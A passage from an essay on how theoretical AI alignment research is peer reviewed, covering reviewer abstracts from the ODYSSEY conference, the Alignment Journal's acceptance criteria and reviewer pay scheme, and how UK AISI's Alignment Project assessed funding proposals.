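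Some examples come from ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on alignment theory. One reviewer of each accepted paper wrote a public "reviewer abstract" describing the paper's strengths and weaknesses, and the Alignment Journal has reprinted three of them. One paper is about updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory, and asks when an agent that follows it would have no incentive to modify itself. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that the formalism is "dense" and that readers who want new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic", but he still thought the paper worth reading carefully. It tries to define a fair decision problem, one that can penalise an agent only for its pattern of decisions, and decision theories are hard to compare without some agreement on what counts as fair.

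Another paper shows that a wide neural network with random parameters gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when the function inside each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero over a bell curve. An anonymous reviewer called this a "fairly straightforward extension of known results" but considered it useful. The authors use the result to propose a conjecture that gives interpretability researchers a definite target. It says roughly that if such a network has a certain very unlikely property, there must be a short explanation for it in the network's structure.

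The journal picked these abstracts to advertise the format, so they may not be typical. But they show that a reviewer can report that a proof is easy or the notation is awkward without treating that as a verdict on the paper.

Dense notation takes work to read, and the author should do as much of that work as possible. The reviewer can ask for a table of equivalent older terms and a one-page explanation without symbols, and postpone judgment until she has them. If the author never provides them, the reviewer is entitled to spend her time on something else, but she hasn't shown that the paper is wrong.

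Outsiders are harder to treat fairly, because a reviewer who gets 50 papers a month will naturally pick the ones by famous names. Quick first steps help, since she can give every author 20 minutes for a restatement and an example even if she can't give everyone ten hours.

Formal tests may also be unfair to work that isn't ready for mathematics. A commenter on *An Alignment Journal* who thinks most key questions in alignment are philosophical asked whether the new journal would accept very speculative philosophy, which they admitted would be "especially hard for reviewers to judge". If no venue will publish such work, its authors will be tempted to add a theorem to get it accepted.

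### What reviewing bodies do now

Until recently, theoretical alignment work had few dedicated reviewers. Authors posted it on internet forums, where popular posts got many comments but the rest often got little expert attention. ILIAD, the conference series that includes ODYSSEY, began publishing reviewed proceedings after its first meeting in 2024.

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) report in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that the first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months. They randomly assigned each person who submitted a paper two others to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise, and keeping to a consistent standard was harder than expected. They were still satisfied with the overall quality. Riedel said in the comments that they ask whether a paper is worth writing and whether at least a few researchers will find it much more useful than what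 already exists, rather than whether it is new enough to deserve publication. This standard gives authors less reason to hide an old idea under a new name.

ODYSSEY offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. The Alignment Journal, whose managing editors are Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, plans to pay more. Under one possible scheme, it would pay $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and add $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper delivered within three weeks would earn $600. That is decent pay for a day's work and might be enough to get a proof checked properly.

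The journal's scope announcement lists three main criteria for accepting a paper: correctness, insight and value to at least some alignment researchers. The journal asks for claims "precise enough to be wrong", which is similar to asking what the definitions rule out. It does not require strict novelty, and it welcomes failed attempts at formalisation if the author can explain why they failed. Authors must also state caveats as prominently as their seriousness warrants, for example in the abstract. Under this rule, Yudkowsky and Soares would have had to say in their abstract that they lacked an account of counterpossibles.

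Paul Christiano, who advised the funder in 2016, is on the journal's advisory board. At the time of this announcement, the journal was taking papers by invitation only and planned to open to everyone in October 2026. Every submission must already be public under its author's name, so reviewers can easily find out whether the author is an outsider. But anyone can volunteer to review, which may bring in specialists the editors have never heard of.

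The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reviews proposals, rather than finished papers, for the Alignment Project, a fund for all kinds of alignment research that it launched in July 2025. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limits the problem statement to 500 words, and assessors judge whether the project is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. Reviewers can use a short statement to check whether a claim still makes sense without symbols. But the timetable left only a week between the deadline and the shortlist, and AISI received more than 800 applications, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Expert reviewers assessed only the 101 shortlisted proposals in depth, or about one in eight applications. AISI funded 60 of them.

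Some of the fund's rules make false alarms more likely for theorists. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states no preference between theory and experiment, but an application must pass all five criteria. If reviewers wrongly failed a tenth of sound proposals on each criterion, independently, only 59% would pass all five. The recommended project length is four to six months, with payment after progress reports, which suits someone who already knows which theorem to prove. Lead applicants need an employment contract with a host organisation, so an independent researcher can take part only as a collaborator. The guidance also calls for proposals that go beyond "incremental improvements to existing work", which gives applicants some reason to make an old idea look new.

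AISI's researchers helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, so AISI sensibly had a separate panel judge the revised proposals. The fund is now closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

None of these bodies seems to have published how often its reviewers accept unsound work or reject sound work, so nobody can replace the invented 90% and 30% with real numbers. The Alignment Journal expects few submissions at first, and its editors acknowledge that this gives them little statistical power to test their own tools.
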